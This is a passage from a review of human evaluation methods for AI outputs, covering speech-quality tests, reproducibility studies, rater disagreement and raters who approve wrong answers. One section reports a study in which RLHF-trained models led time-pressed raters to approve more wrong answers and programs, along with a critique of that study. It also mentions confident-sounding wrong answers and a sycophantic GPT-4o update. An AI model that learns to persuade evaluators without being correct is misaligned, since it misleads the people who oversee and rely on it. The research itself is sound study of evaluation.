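| Assumed standard error | 90% interval for the CMOS | Within a margin of 0.06? | Within a margin of 0.19? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.06 to +0.04 | Barely | Yes |
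| 0.05 | −0.09 to +0.07 | No | Yes |
| 0.08 | −0.14 to +0.12 | No | Yes |

There is good evidence that NaturalSpeech came closer to the recordings than VITS did, but it probably doesn't rule out a gap between NaturalSpeech and the recordings as large as the one the researchers counted as an improvement elsewhere. If NaturalSpeech and the recordings were truly equal and individual grades had a standard deviation of 1, a team would need about 2,400 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 0.06. This test had about 1,000 comparisons, and they may not all have been independent.

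The choice of human recordings mattered too. NaturalSpeech scored 0.01 below the recordings when raters could exclude those with strange rhythms, and 0.09 above them in a test without these exclusions. To the researchers' credit, the exclusions made their claim harder to establish. But the 0.10 gap between the two results is larger than many of the differences they interpret, although some of it may be chance.

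Later papers in the series used looser standards. *NaturalSpeech 2* (2023) treated a difference of 0.04 as "on par". *NaturalSpeech 3* (2024) claimed human-level quality on a collection with many speakers after scoring 0.08 below the recordings, a larger gap than the 0.06 the first study counted as a loss. Fixing a margin before the tests would have prevented this.

Tan and colleagues limited their claim to one dataset and said that expressive speech and long audiobooks were still unsolved. Even a successful equivalence test would apply only to the kinds of sentences and listeners it included.

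### Repeating evaluations of generated text

To repeat a test, researchers need to know how the first team ran it. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, examined human evaluations in language research from 2018 to 2022 as part of ReproHum. They first excluded those that would cost too much to repeat or needed rare experts. Of the remaining 116 papers, only about 5% made enough information public to repeat the experiment. After up to three emails to the original teams, the figure rose to roughly 20%.

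In a separate random sample of 26 experiments, the number of raters was clear in 14, and whether raters had received detailed instructions was clear in only three. For speech, Cooper and colleagues say every paper should report at least the number of raters, clips and ratings per clip, along with the question, the scale and the statistical test.

Belz and colleagues also compared earlier repeat studies with the originals. No repeat ranked the systems in the same order as the original on every quality measured, though the order stayed the same on a few qualities. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* that a consistent order is essential, because without it developers have no sound basis for choosing which system to launch.

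More recent repeats have had mixed results. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report on six experiments that laboratories repeated once or twice:

| What raters did | Raters in each repeat | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the most and least informative of four summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Picked the text closer in meaning to the original | 120 | 6 of 6, in both repeats |
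| Scored the readability of questions and answers from 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Chose the better of two summaries | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Scored from 0 to 100 how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Marked definitions of scientific terms as correct or wrong | 2 | 1 of 3 |

The readability scores fell by between 0.57 and 0.94 points in the repeat, but the order stayed the same. In the test with the 0-to-100 scale, the system that originally scored highest, at 90, scored 46 in the repeat and came last. The reversal between the two summarizers is less serious because they were nearly tied in that repeat, with average ranks of 1.49 and 1.46.

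Across the series, Belz and colleagues found that results tended to repeat better with more raters, fewer possible answers and simpler questions. Comparisons also varied less than direct scores. But these features often occur together, and there are too few experiments to separate their effects. The test of informative summaries repeated almost perfectly with only seven raters, so a large panel isn't always necessary.

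When two runs disagree, it is hard to know which one to trust. Belz and colleagues had language models judge the same outputs, and for the scientific definitions the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters had. The researchers take this as a sign that the repeat was the outlier. That is quite possible with two raters in each run, but the models could also share a bias with the original raters.

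Some repeated tests support the original claims without matching every figure. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank three explanations for each of 40 fact-checked claims, and found patterns similar to those in the first study. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a repeated test of a tool that finds translation errors. The main claims held, but the results differed in places even with the same data, interface and guidelines.

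A careful repeat can also expose mistakes that standard errors don't measure. Thomson, Reiter and Belz report flaws in every experiment they selected for a coordinated set of repeats (*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*). Some teams had loaded outputs from the wrong systems, excluded raters without a rule set in advance, or published incorrect numbers. More raters would have narrowed the intervals around those results without correcting the results. The same errors can spread to automatic evaluation, because researchers increasingly use human ratings to check AI judges, according to *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026).

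## Why raters disagree

Two runs of a large test can produce the same winner even though the raters in each run disagree about many of the outputs. The average hides this disagreement, which can have very different causes, such as differences in taste or carelessness. A team that confuses these two will either throw away good ratings as careless or try to learn from noise as if it reflected taste.

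### The parts of a rating

A single score mixes several things together. One way to separate them is to treat the score as a sum. Here is an invented example for a speech clip that a rater scored 4:

| Part of the score | What it stands for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | All raters, all clips | 3.5 |
| System | This system is better than most | +0.5 |
| Output | This clip stumbles over a name | −0.3 |
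| Severity | This rater gives low scores to everything | −0.4 |
| Taste | This rater likes this reading more than others do | +0.3 |
| Error | The rater was in a good mood | +0.4 |
| Score | | 4.0 |

If every rater scores every clip, averages are enough to estimate the first four parts. A system's average shows how good the system is, a clip's average shows how the clip differs from the system's other clips, and a rater's average shows how severe the rater is.

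Raters can differ a lot in how severely they score and still rank things in the same order. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of whether language models produce content that harms disabled people, four raters scored a set of prompts for harmfulness. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

Taste and error are harder to separate because both are specific to one rater and one clip, and a single score gives only their sum. If the same person scores the same clip again, taste stays the same but error changes, so the difference between the two scores contains only error. The variance of that difference is twice the variance of the error. Suppose the scores have a variance of 0.8 after removing the other parts, and the differences between first and second scores have a variance of 1.0. Then error accounts for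 0.5 of the 0.8, and taste for the other 0.3.

Having raters score the same clip twice can separate taste from error only if they have forgotten their first score and their taste hasn't changed. A rater who remembers the first score and repeats it will seem to have strong tastes and no error. A preference for a whole system is easier to detect because it shows up across many clips, even if the rater hears each one only once.

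### What agreement statistics measure

Most studies don't ask anyone to rate an output twice. They report how often different raters agree, usually corrected for chance. The most common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Suppose two raters choose between A and B, and each picks A half the time. By chance, both would pick A in 25% of pairs and B in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 68% of pairs, kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

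Kappa, which measures how much raters agree beyond chance, depends on how common each label is. If two raters each label 90% of answers harmful and the rest harmless, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is only 0.17.

A low kappa can't tell a team why its raters disagree. At least three situations produce 68% agreement and a kappa of 0.36:

| Situation | How many raters would vote on one pair | What one rater would do if asked again |
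|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the same clip but picks it only 80% of the time | 80–20 | Repeat the choice 68% of the time |
| 80% of people always prefer one clip and 20% always prefer the other | 80–20 | Always repeat the choice |
| Everyone knows the answer for 36% of pairs and guesses on the rest | Unanimous on some pairs, about 50–50 on the others | Always repeat the choice on some pairs, half the time on the others |

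In the first situation, the ratings are noisy but useful. A majority of three raters will pick the better clip 90% of the time, and a larger panel will do better. In the second, a larger panel only confirms that a fifth of listeners want something else. In the third, no number of raters will settle the pairs on which people are guessing.

Measured agreement can also depend heavily on whether the team compares averages or single verdicts. The *DisaBench* raters ranked whole categories almost identically, but their average kappa was only 0.31 when they labelled individual answers harmful or safe.

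### How often trained raters agree about speech

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech clips for *SpeechJudge*. They hired and trained 69 professional raters from a Chinese annotation company, who worked for two months. The clips came from six speech systems and were in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two.

The raters wore headphones and said which clip sounded more like a real person talking. The guidelines explained what to listen for, including robotic tones, flat intonation, badly placed pauses and wrong stress, and told raters to ignore minor mistakes in individual words. Raters could say that one clip was slightly or significantly more natural, or call a tie. Two people judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed. For the analysis, the team ignored the strength of each preference and kept only "A", "B" or "tie":

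| Category | Example of the votes | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | A, A | 51.5% |
| Weak agreement | A, A, tie; or tie, tie, A | 17.2% |
| Weak disagreement | A, A, B | 31.3% together with the next row |
| Full disagreement | A, B, tie | |

"Full agreement" is a weaker standard than it sounds, because it usually means that just two people rated the pair and gave the same answer. The average pair got 2.49 ratings, so about half the pairs never needed a third rater, and these must be nearly all of the pairs with full agreement. Two people choosing at random among three answers would agree a third of the time.

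The team also calculated the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree, first with ties as a third possible answer and then only for preferences between A and B:

| Speech | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, English | 54.9% | 61.7% |
| Regular, Chinese | 55.5% | 74.4% |
| Expressive, English | 50.2% | 59.9% |
| Expressive, Chinese | 49.5% | 73.0% |
| Expressive, mixed languages | 36.3% | 62.5% |
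| All | 50.7% | 69.0% |

If raters choose A and B equally often, 69.0% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38. This level of agreement is typical for generated outputs. The team cites 72.6% for the answers used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, and 65.3% for a collection of generated images.

Agreement is lower for expressive speech, which includes emotional voices, accents, whispers and video game characters. The SpeechJudge team takes this as a sign that such speech is inherently harder to judge, but excluding ties shrinks the gap within each language from five or six percentage points to less than two. Raters of expressive speech seem to disagree mainly about whether there is a difference worth reporting, and much less about which clip is better. Sentences that mix languages, which occur only in the expressive set, also lower its average agreement.

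Language makes a bigger difference. Without ties, raters agreed on 74.4% of regular Chinese pairs and 61.7% of English ones. Most raters were native Mandarin speakers, so they may have been less sure what natural English sounds like. The team also suggests that the systems may be better at English, which would leave smaller differences to hear. Having native English speakers judge the same clips would test both explanations.

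One rater agreed with the others less than 30% of the time, and the team removed that person's ratings. This was probably sensible, because random clicking would produce about 30% agreement. But a rule that drops people for disagreeing treats all disagreement as error, and a stricter version would also drop people with unusual tastes.

### Four explanations for the same split

When one rater prefers clip A and another prefers clip B, one of them may have made an error, such as missing a slurred word. In that case, the remedy is more raters or better headphones.

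They may also have different tastes, which more raters wouldn't change. One likes a lively reading and the other a calm one.

Raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. If one rater takes "quality" to mean clean audio and another takes it to mean convincing intonation, they can disagree about a clip even when they hear the same strengths and faults.

Questions about text leave even more room for interpretation. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One answer lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes, another gently suggests seeing a doctor, and a third says the user is surely healthy and needs sleep. Any of the three could count as "better", depending on whether the rater cares most about accuracy, referral to an expert or avoiding anxiety.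 Raters have to rank these aims themselves if the instructions don't.

Raters may disagree because they interpret the question differently or because their tastes differ. Having them rate the same outputs again can't show which, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" will also be consistent. The experimenter has to ask raters what they thought the question meant, or reword it and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

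The last possibility is that neither rater had a preference. The form required an answer, so each of them gave one.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

In the ICML position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this last case is common and that developers have largely ignored it. They say researchers have worked hard on how to combine ratings, but should first check whether the ratings express preferences at all.

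The idea that people may answer without having a preference comes from opinion research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Later studies found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Such a preference still carries some information, since a person who picks A in 75% of contexts leans towards A, while an answer from someone with no preference carries none.

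Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, for cases where someone had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

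The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to a missing preference, 14 to a preference formed on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task and 1 to a real but unsettled opinion. These labels are interpretations, based on reading each exchange and asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. All 18 contradictions about greetings and similar small talk therefore counted as missing preferences. A rater who was tired, or who had just seen a much better or worse answer, could give the same contradictory ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks.

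The researchers picked the 44 cases because they were contradictory, so these cases also can't show how often people contradict themselves. The paper's figures for this are hard to reconcile. In one table, 20% of 683 similar pairs from PRISM are contradictory. In another, which uses the same similarity threshold, 55% of about 44,000 pairs are. Some of the pairs involve different answers to the same prompt, which a rater can reasonably score differently.

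### What the 18.6% figure measures

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. Their data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 AI prompts from 0 to 100.

Nobody in that study rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by sorting the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same person's scores. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent, and a ratio near or above 1 as inconsistent.

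This measure is reasonable only if all requests on a theme are about equally harmful, and Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that range from harmless to clearly dangerous. If five requests about privacy become steadily more harmful, a rater who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has followed the differences closely, while a rater who gives each of them 80 has reacted only to the topic. If both raters' scores vary equally over the whole test, the careful rater can get a ratio near 1 and the other gets 0, so the filter would keep the second rater instead of the careful one.

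It also removed far more people than the phrase "inconsistent raters" suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues split the panel at the median, so they dropped half of it. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict, with scores above 50 counting as harmful:

| Raters kept | Verdicts that differ from the full panel's | Share of 150 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The more consistent half | 17 | 11.3% |
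| The less consistent half | 11 | 7.3% |

Neither result matches the published 18.6%. The two add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine two opposite filters, but the paper doesn't explain it. By these counts, removing the less consistent half changes about one in nine verdicts.

Keeping only the supposedly worse raters changed 11 verdicts, but some of those changes may be due to chance. About two thirds of the requests were meant to have intermediate levels of harm, and verdicts on borderline cases can change with any new group of five people. A fair test would also show how many verdicts change when the team drops a random half of the raters.

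The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half's. Because everyone rated the same requests, filtering out the less consistent half raises the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 that Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to filtering. They infer that inconsistent raters are too permissive. It is equally possible that the filter selects severe raters, since someone who scores every request on an alarming topic near 100 has little room to vary within that topic.

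The filtered verdicts are therefore different, but the study doesn't show that they are better. Testing that would require an independent standard, such as whether the remaining raters give the same verdicts a month later. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether such filtering improves a reward model. Their broader point, which doesn't depend on the 18.6% figure, is that developers could roughly estimate how much of their data is noise by having people rate a small share of outputs twice.

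### Disagreement as information

Other researchers think filtering is the wrong response to disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of chatbot comparisons and argues that most disagreement comes from differences in what people like rather than from mistakes. It counted a pair of answers as divergent if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

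| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Divergent pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite answers | 11% | 15% |
| Kappa, with larger disagreements counting more | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The researchers then read samples of the divergent pairs and listed likely causes, often several for one pair. Length was the most common, listed for 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting was listed for 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous prompt for 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed, were listed for 14% and 24%.

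This is suggestive, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the raters. To show that length divides people, they would also have to count how often answers differ in length when raters agree, because raters may not care about the difference. The researchers' own labels matched only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Strong preferences in opposite directions are better evidence of real disagreement, because people who are guessing would be more likely to choose "slightly better" or a tie. Only asking the same raters again could show that these preferences last.

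Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, add that a vote for one answer doesn't mean the others are bad. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" is when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A system trained to give only the most popular answer would leave out the other.

In a study by Chua and colleagues, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who could accept as many answers as they liked and gave a reason each time. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more raters. The researchers call the runners-up a hidden consensus that choosing a single winner would discard.

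The raters could have produced the 79% without sharing any views about particular answers, because they approved most answers (625 of 963, or 65%). If each rating were independent and had a 65% chance of being an approval, an answer would get at least two approvals out of three 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such answers.

In 70% of the study's cases, a rater found more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice would have hidden. The written reasons also show that some approvals had a basis. For example, two raters accepted a reading of a village proverb as a friendly invitation, although another answer got all three votes. But a rater who accepts two answers may still prefer one, so a developer who wants to know which answer people like best still has to ask.

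The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chua and colleagues look at questions on which people have reasons for different answers, while Ghafouri and colleagues' clearest cases are greetings. Both groups would want a developer to know which kind of disagreement a prompt produces before averaging the ratings.

### Differences between groups of raters

If tastes or standards differ between groups, a score also depends on who was on the panel. *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared men's and women's scores in BVCC, the collection of clips from 187 systems that Cooper and Yamagishi also used. On the five-point scale, men gave an average of 2.99 and women 2.89. The gap was the same for male and female voices.

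| Average score of the clip | How much higher men scored it |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.167 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.124 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.097 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.030 |

The gap may shrink at the top of the scale because there is little room left. Ren and colleagues point out that a fixed correction can't remove a gap that changes with quality.

Men give scores about 0.10 higher than women on average. This difference is small, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of individual scores, which is about 1.2. Changing the share of men on a panel from 45% to 60% would raise a system's score by 0.015. When the same people rate two systems, most of the effect cancels.

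The gap is also less certain than the published *p*-value of about 5 in 100 quadrillion suggests. Ren and colleagues treated some 39,000 ratings as independent, although they came from about 300 people who gave roughly 130 each. After correcting for repeated ratings by the same person (the design effect), the gap would no longer be significant at the 5% level if lasting differences between raters made up more than about 14% of the variance. A few unusually generous men could then explain it. Resampling whole raters would settle whether the gap is significant in this dataset, but testing whether it exists elsewhere would require other datasets.

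Group membership explained little in PluriHarms either. Demographic and psychological traits accounted for about 2% of the variance in harm scores, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed traits to interact, while features of the requests accounted for 27%. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher harm scores, and men and more educated people gave lower ones. Most disagreement was therefore between people with similar traits, so a panel with the right mix of men and women, or of educational levels, would still disagree.

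## When raters agree on the wrong answer

When raters disagree, a team can at least see that something needs explaining. But if every rater approves the same false answer, the agreement statistics look excellent and the team has no reason to check the answer.

Suppose raters mark 100 answers as true or false. Sixty are true, 20 are obviously false, and 20 are false but well written. Every rater rejects the obviously false answers and approves the other 80. Agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, although the raters approved half the false answers.

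Adding raters can make a wrong majority more likely. If a false answer is convincing enough that each rater independently has a 70% chance of approving it, the majority will approve it 78% of the time with three raters and 95% of the time with 15. If each rater has only a 30% chance of approving it, adding raters helps, and the majority will approve it 22% of the time with three raters but only 5% of the time with 15.

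### Judgements that can be wrong

Raters can agree on a wrong answer only when the right answer does not depend on their opinion, as with the date of an event, whether a program works, or whether a translation leaves out a sentence. If nearly all listeners in a fair sample find a voice pleasant, it is pleasant to people like them, even if an expert disagrees. The same is true of how funny a joke is or how beautiful a picture looks.

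A team can draw the wrong conclusion from a sincere preference, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Many rating scales also mix questions of preference with questions of fact. A rating of "overall quality" covers both how well an answer reads and whether it is true, and raters can judge the writing much faster than the accuracy.

### Cues that replace checking

Raters can tell whether an answer sounds confident more easily than they can check its facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording affects how many mistakes raters notice. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction to each request. One instruction was to sound authoritative, like someone who knew the topic well, and another was to sound cautious and uncertain. Two more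 were to use short words suitable for a child or an expert's technical terms.

One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of the outputs, and another marked errors. A third group's ratings of assertiveness and complexity confirmed that the instructions had worked. Because the instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models made, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

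Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. This gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a special instruction, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on the workers' estimates.

These results depend on labels from the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. More assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this may be partly because better answers sound more assertive.

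Agreement between the crowd workers gave little warning of the problem. In a related test without the special instructions, their agreement on factual errors, corrected for chance, was 0.64, the lowest for any type of error but still good according to the researchers. The same test included answers to a different question. Raters correctly scored these lower, but they also marked more factual errors in them, though irrelevance doesn't make an answer false. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgements.

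Confident wording still influences people in more recent tests. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They often relied on strongly worded answers in all five languages studied. In a separate test of models on exam questions, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 39% and 49% of those from two Llama models.

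Relying on confident wording is sometimes reasonable. GPT-4o answered between 76% and 81% of the questions correctly, depending on the language, and about 85% of its confidently worded answers were correct. For the Llama models, however, accuracy did not vary significantly with the strength of the wording.

Labels that say who wrote a text can also influence people. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that they bias people's judgements of faulty arguments more than they bias language models' judgements.

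### Form and content

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had already shown how much untrained raters depend on the surface of a text. In the study, 780 crowd workers each read five stories, news articles or recipes and said whether a person or a machine had written them. Raters were right 58% of the time when the machine-written texts came from GPT-2, and 50% when they came from the newer GPT-3, the rate expected from guessing. They judged almost two thirds of the GPT-3 texts to be human-written.

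These raters hardly agreed about individual texts, but they tended to look for the same things. In a sample of 150 explanations, comments about form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. GPT-3 wrote fluently, so form was unlikely to reveal which texts it had written. Raters still said "definitely" in about half their answers, roughly as often as they had with GPT-2.

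Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training. The most effective gave raters three practice texts with the correct answers and explanations, but it raised accuracy only to 55%, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. All these figures measure whether people can tell who wrote a text, not whether GPT-3's articles were as accurate as the journalists'.

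Newer studies of chatbot answers show signs of the same habit. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) rewarded dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible, and missed factual errors. When their scores were unanimous, they explained them differently, so agreement didn't mean that they had seen the same merits.

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a paper on health chatbots, participants found accuracy hard to judge and were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. But the human judges still penalized subtle factual errors that AI judges tended to overlook, so human ratings can be useful even when raters are unsure about accuracy.

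### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often raters approve wrong outputs when they have little time. The study compared outputs from the same models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a set of tests (34 on average).

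The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

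| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

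Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct, so the rise in approval came mostly from raters approving more wrong outputs. With the reward model built for the reading task, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. This suggests that the arguments were leading raters towards the wrong answer, and that a lack of time to read was not the only problem.

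Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Raters of the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. A few gullible people don't explain it either, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting.

Whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect is less certain. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the training process cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was never given the passage at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check whether it was correct.

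Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it hadn't improved in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two settings, although they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut off.

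The ratings are still informative. Experienced people with three minutes per question approved most of the wrong answers they saw from the trained models. But a model without access to the evidence can learn little except how to sound right, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often this happens when developers train a model properly.

### Expert raters

Translation offers some of the best evidence on whether experts notice what other raters miss, because a bilingual expert can compare each sentence with the original. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared ten human and machine translations of the same texts. Crowd workers and professional translators rated them on the same scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and a separate group of professionals marked individual errors. The Conference on Machine Translation, which compares systems every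 year, had already ranked most of these translations using its own raters.

| Translation | Conference | Crowd workers | Professionals, one score | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, English to German | 10th of 10 | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Second human version, Chinese to English | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP, a machine system, Chinese to English | 8th of 9 | 1st | 7th | 7th |

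The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. One of the human translations was a paraphrase, in which linguists had deliberately moved away from the wording and sentence structure of existing translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers marked it down because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. If so, the crowd workers shared a preference that favoured machine translations.

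The crowd workers also gave the systems more similar scores. For English to German, their averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Each sentence got three professional ratings but only one from the crowd, so the professional averages should be less noisy, but that can't explain why the professionals scored the weakest system a point and a half lower than the crowd did.

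Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found a similar gap with much newer systems. They took English texts with eight Russian translations from the conference's 2024 comparison and had two new groups mark the errors. One group, in-house evaluators who were native Russian speakers with advanced English, followed nearly the same procedure as the conference's raters. The other group, 13 professional translators, used a more detailed scheme.

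| | Conference raters | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Share of the professionals' errors that the group also marked | 21% | 52% | – |

The conference raters missed almost four fifths of the errors that the professionals marked. Agreement statistics could easily hide this, since two hurried raters who both mark nothing agree perfectly. The professionals found only slightly more major errors than the in-house evaluators, so a team that only cares about major errors might not need the most expensive raters.

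Evaluators who mark more errors aren't necessarily more accurate. The professionals marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators had marked, and there is no answer key to settle who was right about the rest. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was among the eight. When the researchers ranked the systems by weighted errors, Yandex's placed outside the top five using the conference raters' annotations, third using the in-house evaluators' and fifth using the professionals'.

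The professionals gave the human translation the highest score for fluency but placed it third for accuracy, behind two machine systems. Whether it came first overall depended on how the researchers combined the ratings.

Time may account for much of the improvement, but neither translation study measured its effect separately. Popov and colleagues' in-house evaluators were better qualified than the conference raters and took more than four times as long. To separate the effects of time and qualifications, an experimenter would have to give equally qualified raters different time limits.

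### Marking errors instead of giving one score

Requiring raters to mark each error in the text makes it harder for them to score a general impression. In Freitag and colleagues' scheme, a major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Lower scores are better. The best human translation into German averaged 0.75 points per segment, and the best machine translation averaged 2.02.

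When the raters were professionals, marking errors instead of giving a single score hardly changed the ranking. The two groups put the ten German translations in the same order, except that two neighbouring systems swapped places. The Chinese–English rankings differed only by a tie in one of them. In this study, replacing crowd workers with professionals made far more difference than replacing scores with marked errors.

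Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking becomes necessary when systems are close. They cite two Chinese–English systems that were 0.04 points apart on the simple scale and further apart in marked errors. But the scales have different ranges, and as a share of the distance between the best and worst translations, the gap was 9% on the simple scale and 12% in marked errors, which is not a large gain. Error marking is more clearly useful for finding out what went wrong. For example, it showed that mistranslated words and phrases caused most of the major errors.

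Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that raters marked errors in two translations 38.5% more consistently on average when they saw the translations side by side. Raters also caught subtle errors that they had overlooked when they saw one translation at a time. System rankings were stable under every method the study tested, including simply choosing the better translation, which took less effort.

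*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several translations at once. Raters marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100. In a test of 12 English–Japanese models, the method took less time and produced less noisy ratings. Less noise makes a result more repeatable, but raters who all lack the same knowledge will still miss the same errors.

### Reference material and help from AI

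Reference material helps if it lets raters check a claim, but it can mislead them if they reward resemblance to it. For the 2020 conference, raters compared Chinese–English translations with a human translation rather than the Chinese original. Their ranking correlated negatively with the one based on the errors the professionals marked. The reference may not have caused this, since the raters were also crowd workers. However, raters in the MUSHRA tests of Hindi and Tamil speech also marked down clips for differing from a reference recording.

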